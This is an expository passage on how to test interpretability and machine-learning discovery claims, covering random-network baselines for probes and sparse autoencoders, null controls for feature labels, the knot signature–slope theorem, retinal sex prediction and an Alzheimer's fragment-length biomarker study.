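A probe, the small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations, has weights of its own and may learn the task by itself. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word has a fixed random label. For example, "river" might always belong to class 3 and "quickly" to class 1. The labels are unrelated to language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy but also gets 92% on the control task, the 97% is weak evidence that the network represents grammar. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) cites this comparison, called selectivity, among earlier efforts to test interpretability claims.

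A control task replaces the labels, but researchers can also keep the labels and replace the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for their number. About 50 of every 1,000 tests on pure noise will pass the usual 5% threshold.

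The paper repeats this with the language model BERT after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They summarised each layer by the main directions in which the activations varied, then tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations were nominally significant, but the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and they expect that a correction would remove these results.

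A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests helps less here, because the activations may really contain information about sentiment. Random layers scramble the words of a review but don't erase them, and a word like "awful" is informative however the network encodes it. To find out what training added, researchers need to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on random networks, rather than with chance.

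Suppose a researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on N randomised copies, and k of the copies score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1).

With N = 99, a network that beats every copy has p = 1/100 = 0.01. If seven copies match or beat it, p = 8/100 = 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. These values follow because, if training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It would come first 1% of the time and in the top five 5% of the time. The added 1 counts the real network itself, so p can never be zero. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the threshold.

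The multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study returns if the researcher tests every layer. BERT has 12 layers plus the initial word embeddings, which makes 13 tests. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 13, giving about 0.0038. 99 copies cannot produce a p-value that low, so the researcher would need at least 259. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each copy requires fewer copies because it is a single test.

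*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments of this kind, each with 100 randomised networks:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show a rising trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
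- **Locations in a small Pythia model.** The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on it, and by the end the trained network was clearly ahead.

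A probe that gets most of its accuracy from individual words may be a poor way to detect anything more, so the sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The locations experiment shows why the choice of random network matters. Comparing against a network with fully random weights tests whether training contributed anything, while comparing against one that keeps the trained embeddings tests whether the layers above them contributed anything. Comparisons that use shuffled labels or partly trained networks test other things.

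### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a list of features. There are thousands of features, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe what each one means. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions show that a network has learned something. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

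For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features based on text that activated them. To score a description, the researchers marked words in new examples, and the language model used the description to judge which examples had the right words marked. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower. The researchers also included a null control in which every word received new random noise each time it appeared. This control scored close to chance, so the scoring method can detect a complete lack of structure.

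The random networks' features lacked abstraction. They mostly responded to one particular word or a few words, in late layers as much as in early ones, whereas later features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. A description such as "activates on the word *river*" can be correct and easy to confirm even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers may preserve or even amplify, but they leave the cause open. They also mention that in earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so the problem may be less severe outside language.

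In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. In two versions, they fixed either the directions that features add to the reconstruction or the patterns that activate features at random values, then trained the rest. In a third, they also trained the directions, but kept them within a limited distance of their random starting points. The table shows the main scores, each with a maximum of 1.

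| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores don't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They don't prove that the fully trained features are meaningless, because the partly random autoencoders also learned a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues confirmed the problem with the scores on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested rebuilt about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, found 43%, and nearly all of them when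 the features were equally common. When some features were rarer, all four designs had about the same reconstruction score, even though TopK found far more features.

### When several explanations fit

Scoring better on a trained network than on a random one is a minimal test for an explanation. Passing it shows that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations of that difference may remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes.

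Underspecification means that the observations are too limited for us to choose between explanations. Suppose one probe detects the past tense from verb endings and another from words like "yesterday". If both classify every test sentence correctly, the test gives no reason to prefer either. According to the paper, this mainly affects attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the usual remedy is to restrict the explanations allowed, for example by requiring simpler probes.

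Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits. In the paper's minimal example, the input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the one containing only B and the one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no general preference for simplicity can break the tie because they play identical roles.

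A different intervention can rule out the simpler circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit containing both. Preferring simpler explanations might help with underspecification, but it would not have helped here because the simpler circuits were wrong. But in a large network, the backup routes may operate only on certain inputs, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal them. Until they do, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit.

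### Feature labels that pass every null control

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) uses an example from physics to examine what it means for an explanation to pass a test. Researchers often reduce a complicated system to a few variables and accept the reduction if the variables' current values predict their future values. A reduction that maps every state to zero predicts its own future values perfectly but contains no information about the system. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

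The study defines three rates to describe how well an acceptance test works:

| Rate | What it measures | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance rate | Share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts | A test that accepts explanations with no content |
| Positive acceptance rate | Share of known genuine candidates that the test accepts | A test so strict that it rejects good explanations |
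| Consequence agreement rate | Share of accepted candidates, leaving out the known nulls, that a separate test of their consequences supports | Reading more into acceptance than the test established |

The researchers applied this approach to feature labels in four sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models. They labelled each feature with the next token (a word or part of a word) that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. For each autoencoder they built four null controls: a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a real feature and a feature that almost never activated. The test rejected all 16 controls, but they were easy to reject because none had an over-representation ratio above 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy copies had ratios between 137 and 187.

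The researchers then removed the contribution of each of the 150 most strongly labelled features in each autoencoder from the network. If a label describes what its feature does, the network should get worse at predicting the labelled word in particular. Of the 600 features, 191 had labels that were too rare in the test text to judge. More than half of those 191 shared one label, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test text. Another four features had no suitable control. Among the remaining 405, the test supported 45% of the labels (95% confidence interval 29% to 58%).

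For comparison, the researchers ablated features with different labels that were active about as often and as strongly. Ablation supported only 0.5% of these matched controls. The labels therefore carry information about what features do, but more than half of the labels that had passed the first test failed the second.

A correct label can fail the ablation test because the network may have a backup route or the test may miss real effects. To measure how often the test misses them, the researchers ablated directions that they had calculated should affect the labelled word. In the two autoencoders on the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the two on the larger model, the calculated directions often had the wrong effect, so they could not show whether the test worked. On the smaller model alone, 40% of the labelled features and 0% of the controls passed the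 ablation test. Adding a feature where it was normally silent, instead of removing it, supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. However, the added-feature test had no matched controls, so some of those passes may not be evidence that the label is right.

The 0.45 figure also depends on choices in the analysis. It would fall to 0.31 if the 191 untestable labels counted as failures. The researchers chose their main measure before the first run but changed several parts of the procedure after seeing its result, which was 0.46 for the labelled features and 0.07 for the controls. The large gap between the two groups is therefore better established than the claim that 45% of the labels are right.

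## A link between two knot invariants, found by attribution and then proved

Passing a null control shows only that an explanation isn't empty. In mathematics, researchers can sometimes go further and prove that a pattern holds in every case. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern in knots that researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney first noticed through a neural network's predictions and later turned into a theorem.

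### Two ways to describe a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled shoelace with its ends glued together. Two loops are the same knot if you can reshape one into the other without cutting the string. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however the string moves, so loops with different values must be different knots.

The signature, σ, is an algebraic invariant from the 1960s. To compute it, a mathematician chooses independent loops on a surface whose edge is the knot and records in a symmetric matrix how the loops wind around slightly shifted copies of one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. For a knot, it is always even.

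Hyperbolic invariants describe the space around the knot instead. For most knots, this space has a geometry of constant negative curvature, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Each of these knots has only one such geometry, so any measurement of it, such as its volume, is an invariant. Other measurements describe the cusp, a tube-shaped region around the knot. The tube's boundary unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, circles around it. Mathematicians write the sides as complex numbers and rotate the parallelogram so that λ is real and positive. Three numbers then describe it: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ, written Re(μ) and Im(μ).

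*Using machine learning to formulate mathematical conjectures* (Lackenby, 2023) describes knot theory as three quite distinct subfields, one of which is hyperbolic knot theory. The signature belongs to a different part of the subject, and DeepMind (2021) said that existing theory had not suggested a link between the signature and the geometry. But mathematicians did not think such links were impossible. A conjecture from 1997 connects hyperbolic volume to another algebraic invariant, and Davies and colleagues began with the hypothesis that more links existed. They chose the signature partly because it is an integer and easy to calculate. The link therefore filled a gap in prior knowledge, which takes less evidence than overturning a firm belief, such as the doctors' belief that asthma is dangerous.

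### From predictions to the natural slope

The team computed invariants for the roughly 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, and for about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature from the hyperbolic invariants. The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots in a held-out test set, against 25% by chance. Every wrong prediction was off by 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are even.

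To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers averaged the size of the gradient for each one:

r_i = (1/|X|) Σ_{x∈X} |∂L/∂x_i|

Here X is the set of knots, x_i is one input and L is the network's loss. An input gets a high score if small changes to it have a large effect on the loss. The researchers rescaled the inputs first, since otherwise the scores would depend on the units. They also retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied.

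The three highest scores went to λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ). A new network that received only these three inputs did as well as the original. This is better evidence than the scores, because it doesn't depend on whether gradients are a good guide to importance.

Neither result showed how the three numbers combine. The mathematicians worked that out and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

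Written out, this is λ·Re(μ) / (Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²). For an invented knot with λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, the slope is 8 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 4. Geometrically, the slope describes a straight line that leaves the meridian at a right angle and travels around the tube until it hits the meridian again. The line covers one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. In the example, the line's path is 8 − 4(1 + i) = 4 − 4i, which is perpendicular to 1 + i. Adams writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Knot Theory* that nobody had considered this invariant before.

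A plot of the slope against the signature showed a clear linear trend. A linear model using only the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the network, so the team no longer needed the network.

### A conjecture that fitted the data and was false

The plot suggested that the slope is roughly twice the signature. Davies and colleagues conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

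|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets from different distributions supported this, but the conjecture is false.

Lackenby's slides include a theorem that explains why. If three strands of the knot cross a disc in the same direction, we can cut them at the disc, give one side q full turns, and rejoin them. When q is large, the slope of the new knot is about −9q and twice its signature is about −8q, each to within a fixed error, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The gap between them is therefore about q. Because the volume is bounded, so is the right-hand side of the conjecture, and the gap eventually exceeds it whatever the constants are.

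The same theorem undermines the team's first observation, that the signature and Re(μ) nearly always have the same sign. Suppose three strands of the knot also cross a second disc, two in one direction and one in the other, and we twist them through 10q full turns in the opposite direction to the turns at the first disc. This adds about 10q to the slope but leaves the signature roughly unchanged. The slope is now about q and twice the signature is about −8q, so they have opposite signs.

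Each full turn of three strands adds six crossings to a drawing, so knots in the census, which have at most 16 crossings, have hardly any room for this pattern. Long runs of identical twists must also be rare in random knots. To find counterexamples, the team had to build them, so it generated almost 36,000 knots from repetitive braids. A held-out test set drawn from the original knots could not have revealed the problem, for the same reason that held-out test sets could not reveal the hospital shortcuts. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that results from such a network hold only for the distribution it was trained on, and Lackenby lists a tendency to ignore outliers among the method's difficulties.

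Knot theorists have been misled this way before. Adams describes a network that predicted one invariant from another with 99% accuracy. The knight move conjecture would have explained the relationship, and it held for every knot in the dataset, but mathematicians had already found a counterexample with 38 crossings.

### The corrected theorem

The repaired statement includes one more geometric quantity. There is a constant c such that, for any hyperbolic knot K,

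|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³.

The injectivity radius, inj(K), is the radius of the largest ball that fits without overlapping itself at the narrowest point of the space around the knot, outside the cusp. Heavy twisting creates a very short closed loop, which makes inj(K) small and so raises the limit. Halving inj(K) multiplies the limit by eight. The product vol(K) inj(K)⁻³ is roughly the number of balls of radius inj(K) needed to fill the space.

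The injectivity radius is seldom very small in practice, which is why the first conjecture looked right for so many knots. A second theorem avoids the factor inj(K)⁻³ by adding a correction to the slope for each short loop that links the knot an odd number of times. The remaining gap is then at most a constant times the volume. The earlier example has three strands, and the theorem in Lackenby's slides gives no such mismatch when the number of strands is even.

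*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) contains the proofs, which rely on an older formula by Gordon and Litherland and do not use the network. For any surface with the knot as its edge, twice the signature equals a number describing how the surface twists along the knot, plus an error of at most twice the number of independent loops on the surface. The remaining task is to find a surface that twists by about the natural slope and has few enough loops.

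The theorem would still be true even if the attribution had been wrong in any of the ways that earlier sections describe. That makes this the firmest example of reading 5, in which the prior was incomplete. The medical signals in the next section have not yet had a test as decisive. The proof guarantees that some constant c exists, but the estimate of its size comes from data. The knots that the team computed show that c is at least 0.23392, and the team thinks it reasonable to conjecture that c is at most 0.3.

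The theorem also connects the geometry of a knot in three dimensions to surfaces in four. A result from 1965 shows that any surface in four-dimensional space with the knot as its edge has at least |σ|/2 handles. Together with the theorem, this implies that the surface has at least (|slope| − c vol(K) inj(K)⁻³)/4 handles. TechTalks' *DeepMind’s AI can untangle knots. But does it guide human intuition?* (2021) reports that Mark Brittenham, a knot theorist at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, told Nature that the new result pointed to something fundamental that his field had yet to understand.

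The fourth and fifth most important inputs in the attribution were the quantities that appear in the two corrected theorems, and Lackenby jokes in his slides that "the machine knew all along". The ranking may well have contained a useful hint. But some inputs would rank fourth and fifth even if they didn't matter, and the network with only three inputs had done just as well, so the team had little reason to look further down the list until the conjecture failed.

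### Whether simpler statistics would have been enough

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the work within days of its publication. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he argues that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result. Deep learning is most useful for images and text, which have many low-level inputs, no small group of which determines the answer. The knot problem had twelve inputs, of which three mattered, and the relationship was simple. Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters. He also objects to the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition. In his view, it indicated to the mathematicians which features seemed important, which was useful but should not be exaggerated.

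A table of correlations, the most basic statistical method, would probably have shown only the link with Re(μ). A knot and its mirror image have the same λ and Im(μ), but their signatures have opposite signs. In a dataset that included every knot along with its mirror image, neither would be correlated with the signature, just as the packaging weight in the parcel example was not correlated with the weight of the contents. Davis's suggestion might still have worked, because a support vector machine can handle combinations of inputs.

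Later work supports him on the size of the network. *KAN* (2024) applies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection rather than a single weight, to the same problem. One with about 200 parameters reached 81.6% accuracy. The paper also reports that a laboratory at Georgia Tech got 80% from an ordinary network with only 60 parameters. Both are neural networks trained after the relationship was known, so they don't show that traditional statistics would have revealed it.

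The same paper disagrees with the original attribution about which part of μ matters most. It describes the 2021 scores as favouring Im(μ), but found that Re(μ) alone gave 65.0% accuracy and Im(μ) alone 43.8%. It suggests that small differences in the algorithms could be responsible. Another possible reason is that a gradient doesn't measure how much an input reveals by itself. Re(μ) determines whether the slope is positive or negative, but for the invented knot above, raising it from 1 to 1.1 changes the slope only from 4 to 3.98, while the same change to Im(μ) reduces the slope to 3.62.

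*KAN* also describes an automatic search for formulas. The most accurate one scored 84.0%, slightly above the natural slope's 83.1%, but it is a long expression of nested sines, arctangents and exponentials. When the researchers told the software to look for a ratio, it produced a formula close to the natural slope that scored 82.8%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking the first formula, which has no obvious geometric meaning and doesn't suggest how to start a proof.

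In another experiment, the networks searched for relationships without a chosen target. *KAN* reports that they rediscovered V = Re(μ)λ for the volume of the cusp, and calls this true by definition. The formula can't be right as printed, because the volume is proportional to the area of the parallelogram, which is its base times its height, or λ·Im(μ). Re(μ) is also negative for many knots, and a volume can't be. The most likely cause is a mislabelled variable, but the mistake shows how easily people can miss an error in a result that resembles something they already know.

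Davies and colleagues had conceded part of Davis's point in advance by saying that older methods can find simple relationships and that machine learning helps more with complicated ones. Geordie Williamson, the Sydney mathematician on the team, wrote in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that deep learning's impact on pure mathematics had so far been "modest". He still found it hard, though possible, to use in his own research.

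### A second conjecture from the same paper

Davis thought deep learning mattered more in the team's other project, which was about permutations, or reorderings of a list. For certain pairs of permutations, mathematicians can draw a graph of the permutations that lie between them and calculate a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the theory of symmetry. According to a conjecture that had been open for 40 years, the graph determines the polynomial, even without labels showing which permutation is which.

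The team trained a network to predict the polynomial from the unlabelled graph, then used gradients to select the most important part of each graph. Edges that involve the first or last item in the list appeared in these parts more often than expected, although the network had never received the labels identifying them. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two pieces, and they proved a formula for computing the polynomial from those pieces.

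That did not settle the old conjecture, because finding the right split requires the labels. Further tests suggested that any split of the same general kind would work, which would make the labels unnecessary. The team checked this on about 3 million graphs for lists of up to seven items and more than 130,000 for lists of eight or nine, found no exception, and published it as a conjecture. The first knot conjecture had also agreed with large datasets, but it failed on knots the team built specifically to break it.

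## Medical signals no specialist had reported: sex in the retina, DNA length in Alzheimer's

Researchers have to test a surprising medical signal on new patients, preferably ones examined by other teams, because they can't prove it the way mathematicians proved the link between a knot's signature and its slope. They have been testing one such signal, a person's sex in a photograph of the retina, since 2017. They have barely begun to test another, the length of DNA fragments in the blood of people with Alzheimer's disease, which two companies reported in January 2026.

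### Sex in a photograph of the eye

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina's blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (a small pit at the centre of an area called the macula). In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 people to estimate risk factors for heart disease. The photographs came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.

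High blood pressure affects the retina's vessels, so doctors could explain why a network predicted systolic pressure from retinal images with an average error of 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 for always guessing the average. They had no such explanation for how it predicted sex. Given a random man and a random woman, the network rated the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time, both among 12,026 new people from UK Biobank and among 999 from EyePACS.

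Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, write that telling a patient's sex from such a photograph had been "inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. Earlier studies had suggested differences between men and women in retinal thickness and blood flow, without reaching a consensus. The prior was therefore that nobody could tell male and female eyes apart in a photograph, even if they differed. This held for specialists in a later experiment, where 26 ophthalmologists had to pick the man's photograph from a pair and were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance.

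The knee X-ray models that seemed to predict who avoided beer show that high accuracy on an unlikely task is a reason to suspect a shortcut. But the shortcut the COVID-19 detectors used, recognising the source of an image, would not have helped much in predicting sex from retinal photographs, because the same services photographed both men and women, and Poplin and colleagues scored each source separately.

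The sex predictions could still have relied on a cue from outside the retina. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list guesses from their colleagues, including the angles between vessels, the thickness of the optic nerve head and, less seriously, traces of mascara. Mascara is not an absurd guess, since *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* describes a classifier whose predictions of low haemoglobin were correlated with eye make-up.

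### Replications with other patients and cameras

Both of the 2017 test groups came from sources that had also supplied training photographs. Korot and colleagues ran a stricter test, training a network on UK Biobank alone and testing it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different model of camera. The network identified the patient's sex correctly in 78.6% of them, compared with the 54.2% it would have scored by always answering "female".

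The network did better on eyes with a healthy fovea (85.4%) than on eyes with disease there (69.4%). Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters for the prediction. But the network was trained mostly on healthy volunteers, so it may do worse on diseased eyes in general. For one UK Biobank photograph, the person's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's prediction was counted as wrong but matched the genetic sex. A single case proves little, but one would expect this kind of mistake if the network was detecting something biological.

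In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues excluded diseased eyes so that their network could not use differences in how often men and women get eye diseases. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), some of the same researchers instead studied only people with diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's vessels, and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and blood sugar. The models in both studies still predicted sex, although less accurately than those in the larger studies.

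| Study | Training photographs | Score (guessing = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 in both test groups |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 on UK Biobank |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | 3,306 | 0.66 and 0.73 in two test groups |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 | 2,071 | 0.72, or 0.75 after earlier training on healthy eyes |

The lower scores probably reflect the smaller training sets, though the studies also differ in their patients and networks. The signal also appears in three-dimensional scans of the retina. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* cites a study by Munk and colleagues in which a network scored 0.90 on these scans and 0.80 on fundus photographs. Make-up and the colour settings of a fundus camera are unlikely to explain the score on the scans.

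This is reading 5. The prior was wrong, because a photograph of the retina does contain information about sex. This conclusion is firm, and it concerns only whether sex can be predicted from the photograph, so researchers could reach it before anyone knew what the information was.

### From heatmaps to measurements

Poplin and colleagues tried to find out what the information was. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 heatmaps for each prediction task without knowing which task a heatmap belonged to. For sex, the heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. The disc's brightness alone can't explain this, since no other task's heatmaps highlighted the disc in more than 33% of cases. However, the heatmaps do not describe the network that scored 0.97. The heatmap method required a different network design, so the researchers made the heatmaps with smaller, less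 accurate models.

Dieck and colleagues tested whether the network recognized female eyes by a genetic patchwork in the retina. In most women, each cell silences one of its two X chromosomes at random, which might leave such a patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so a network that relied on it should have classified them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 photographs from these women as female, and the researchers dropped the idea.

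They next covered small parts of photographs with grey squares to see which ones changed the network's answer. The area around the optic disc mattered in about 80% of 120 photographs, and certain angles between the vessels there were correlated with sex. They taught people a rule based on these angles in an online quiz, and the average score was 54%. The network had scored 82.9%, so it must have used much more than that rule or applied it much better than people can.

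Delavari and colleagues used pictures of what their network had learned only as a source of ideas. The heatmaps were weak evidence in any case, because they came from guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that gave the same maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised a network. The team also used software that altered a photograph to maximise the network's "male" or "female" output. The male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. According to *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, the tubes also appeared when the software started from random noise, so they can't simply have been copied from the photograph.

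From these pictures the researchers wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as "the optic disc is larger in males", and measured each feature in 100 new photographs. Their results show ten hypotheses passing, but they retested only nine, leaving out vessel coverage in the macula. Five of the nine passed again on another 400 photographs, after a correction for multiple tests. The table gives effect sizes for seven of the nine, calculated as the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

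| In male eyes | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Passed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels meet or end | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
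| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Every effect shrank, most by more than two-thirds. This is normal after a small first test, because a difference has to look large to pass, and it often does so partly by luck. Without the second set of photographs, the researchers would have announced a difference in the optic disc that was probably absent or very small.

The last two of the five confirmed differences were barely significant, with corrected p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. The two sets of photographs came from 367 people, so some people must have contributed more than one picture. A standard t-test treats those pictures as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Other research gives some support for the darker area around the disc. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a Japanese group reported higher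 green and blue intensities in female eyes. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference, but their image processing had evened out the colours.

These five features can account for most of what the small 2023 network detected, but only a little of what the 2017 network did. If the number of meeting points is normally distributed, an effect of 0.30 means that a random man has more of them than a random woman about 58% of the time. Combining all five features as though they were independent would raise this to about 65%, which is probably too high because three of them measure much the same thing. A score of 97% would need a single effect of about 2.7.

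Delavari and colleagues then taught the features to people in a session of about 15 minutes. The 26 ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9%, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. People can therefore learn to see some of the signal. The improvement is weaker evidence that they used these five features, because they could have picked up other cues from the session's 50 practice pairs, which came with the correct answers. A comparison group that practised without hearing about the features would have helped show whether the features mattered.

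In the 2025 study, Delavari and colleagues used heatmaps again. In people with diabetic retinopathy, guided Grad-CAM highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the advanced form of the disease in which abnormal vessels grow. They say that heatmaps cannot show which features a network uses and that the idea needs further research. Unlike in 2023, they did not follow up with measurements in new photographs, so the idea remains untested, as the 14 hypotheses were before the first test.

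### An Alzheimer's model that relied on fragment length

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. This cell-free DNA carries methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that affects which genes are active and differs between cell types. Earlier studies had linked methylation to Alzheimer's disease, so researchers expected a model that detects the disease from blood to rely on methylation.

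The model in question is Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA sequences and their methylation. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on its internal activations, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), a joint study by the two companies, describes how they investigated the classifier:

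1. They trained probes on the activations for single DNA fragments. The probes could read both a fragment's methylation and its length, but were less successful with its position in the genome.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the same layer.
3. They used gradients to estimate how much each of the autoencoder's features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
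4. They built a much simpler classifier that used fragment length and nothing else, to see whether length could predict the disease without Pleiades.

The first step is weak evidence. Pleiades reads DNA as a string of tokens, so a longer fragment is a longer input, and an untrained network might well encode its length too. Goodfire reports no comparison with an untrained network. The third step is stronger evidence because it concerns the features that influence the diagnosis, but a feature correlated with length may also respond to something else that varies with length.

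Measuring fragment length at least makes biological sense. In a cell, DNA winds around proteins to form beads called nucleosomes. Each bead holds 147 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), or about 167 with the stretch linking it to the next. Enzymes tend to cut between beads, so fragment lengths reflect how a cell packed its DNA and how it died. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

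Goodfire also plotted the activations and found that fragments of different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve. Goodfire interprets the curve's shape near 147 and 167 as a sign that Pleiades represents those lengths in more detail. But one passage of the study reports that curvature is lowest at 167, and another reports that it peaks there. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about Alzheimer's, because those lengths are important in healthy blood too.

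### Eleven features and 25 people

For the simple classifier, the team calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate features. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, kept the 11 features that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 resamples, and fitted a logistic regression.

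If none of the 2,478 candidates had anything to do with the disease, about 124 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Resampling does not solve this, because a coincidence among the 81 people will recur in most of the resamples. The effective safeguard was a test on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing).

| Classifier | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
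|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three combined | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

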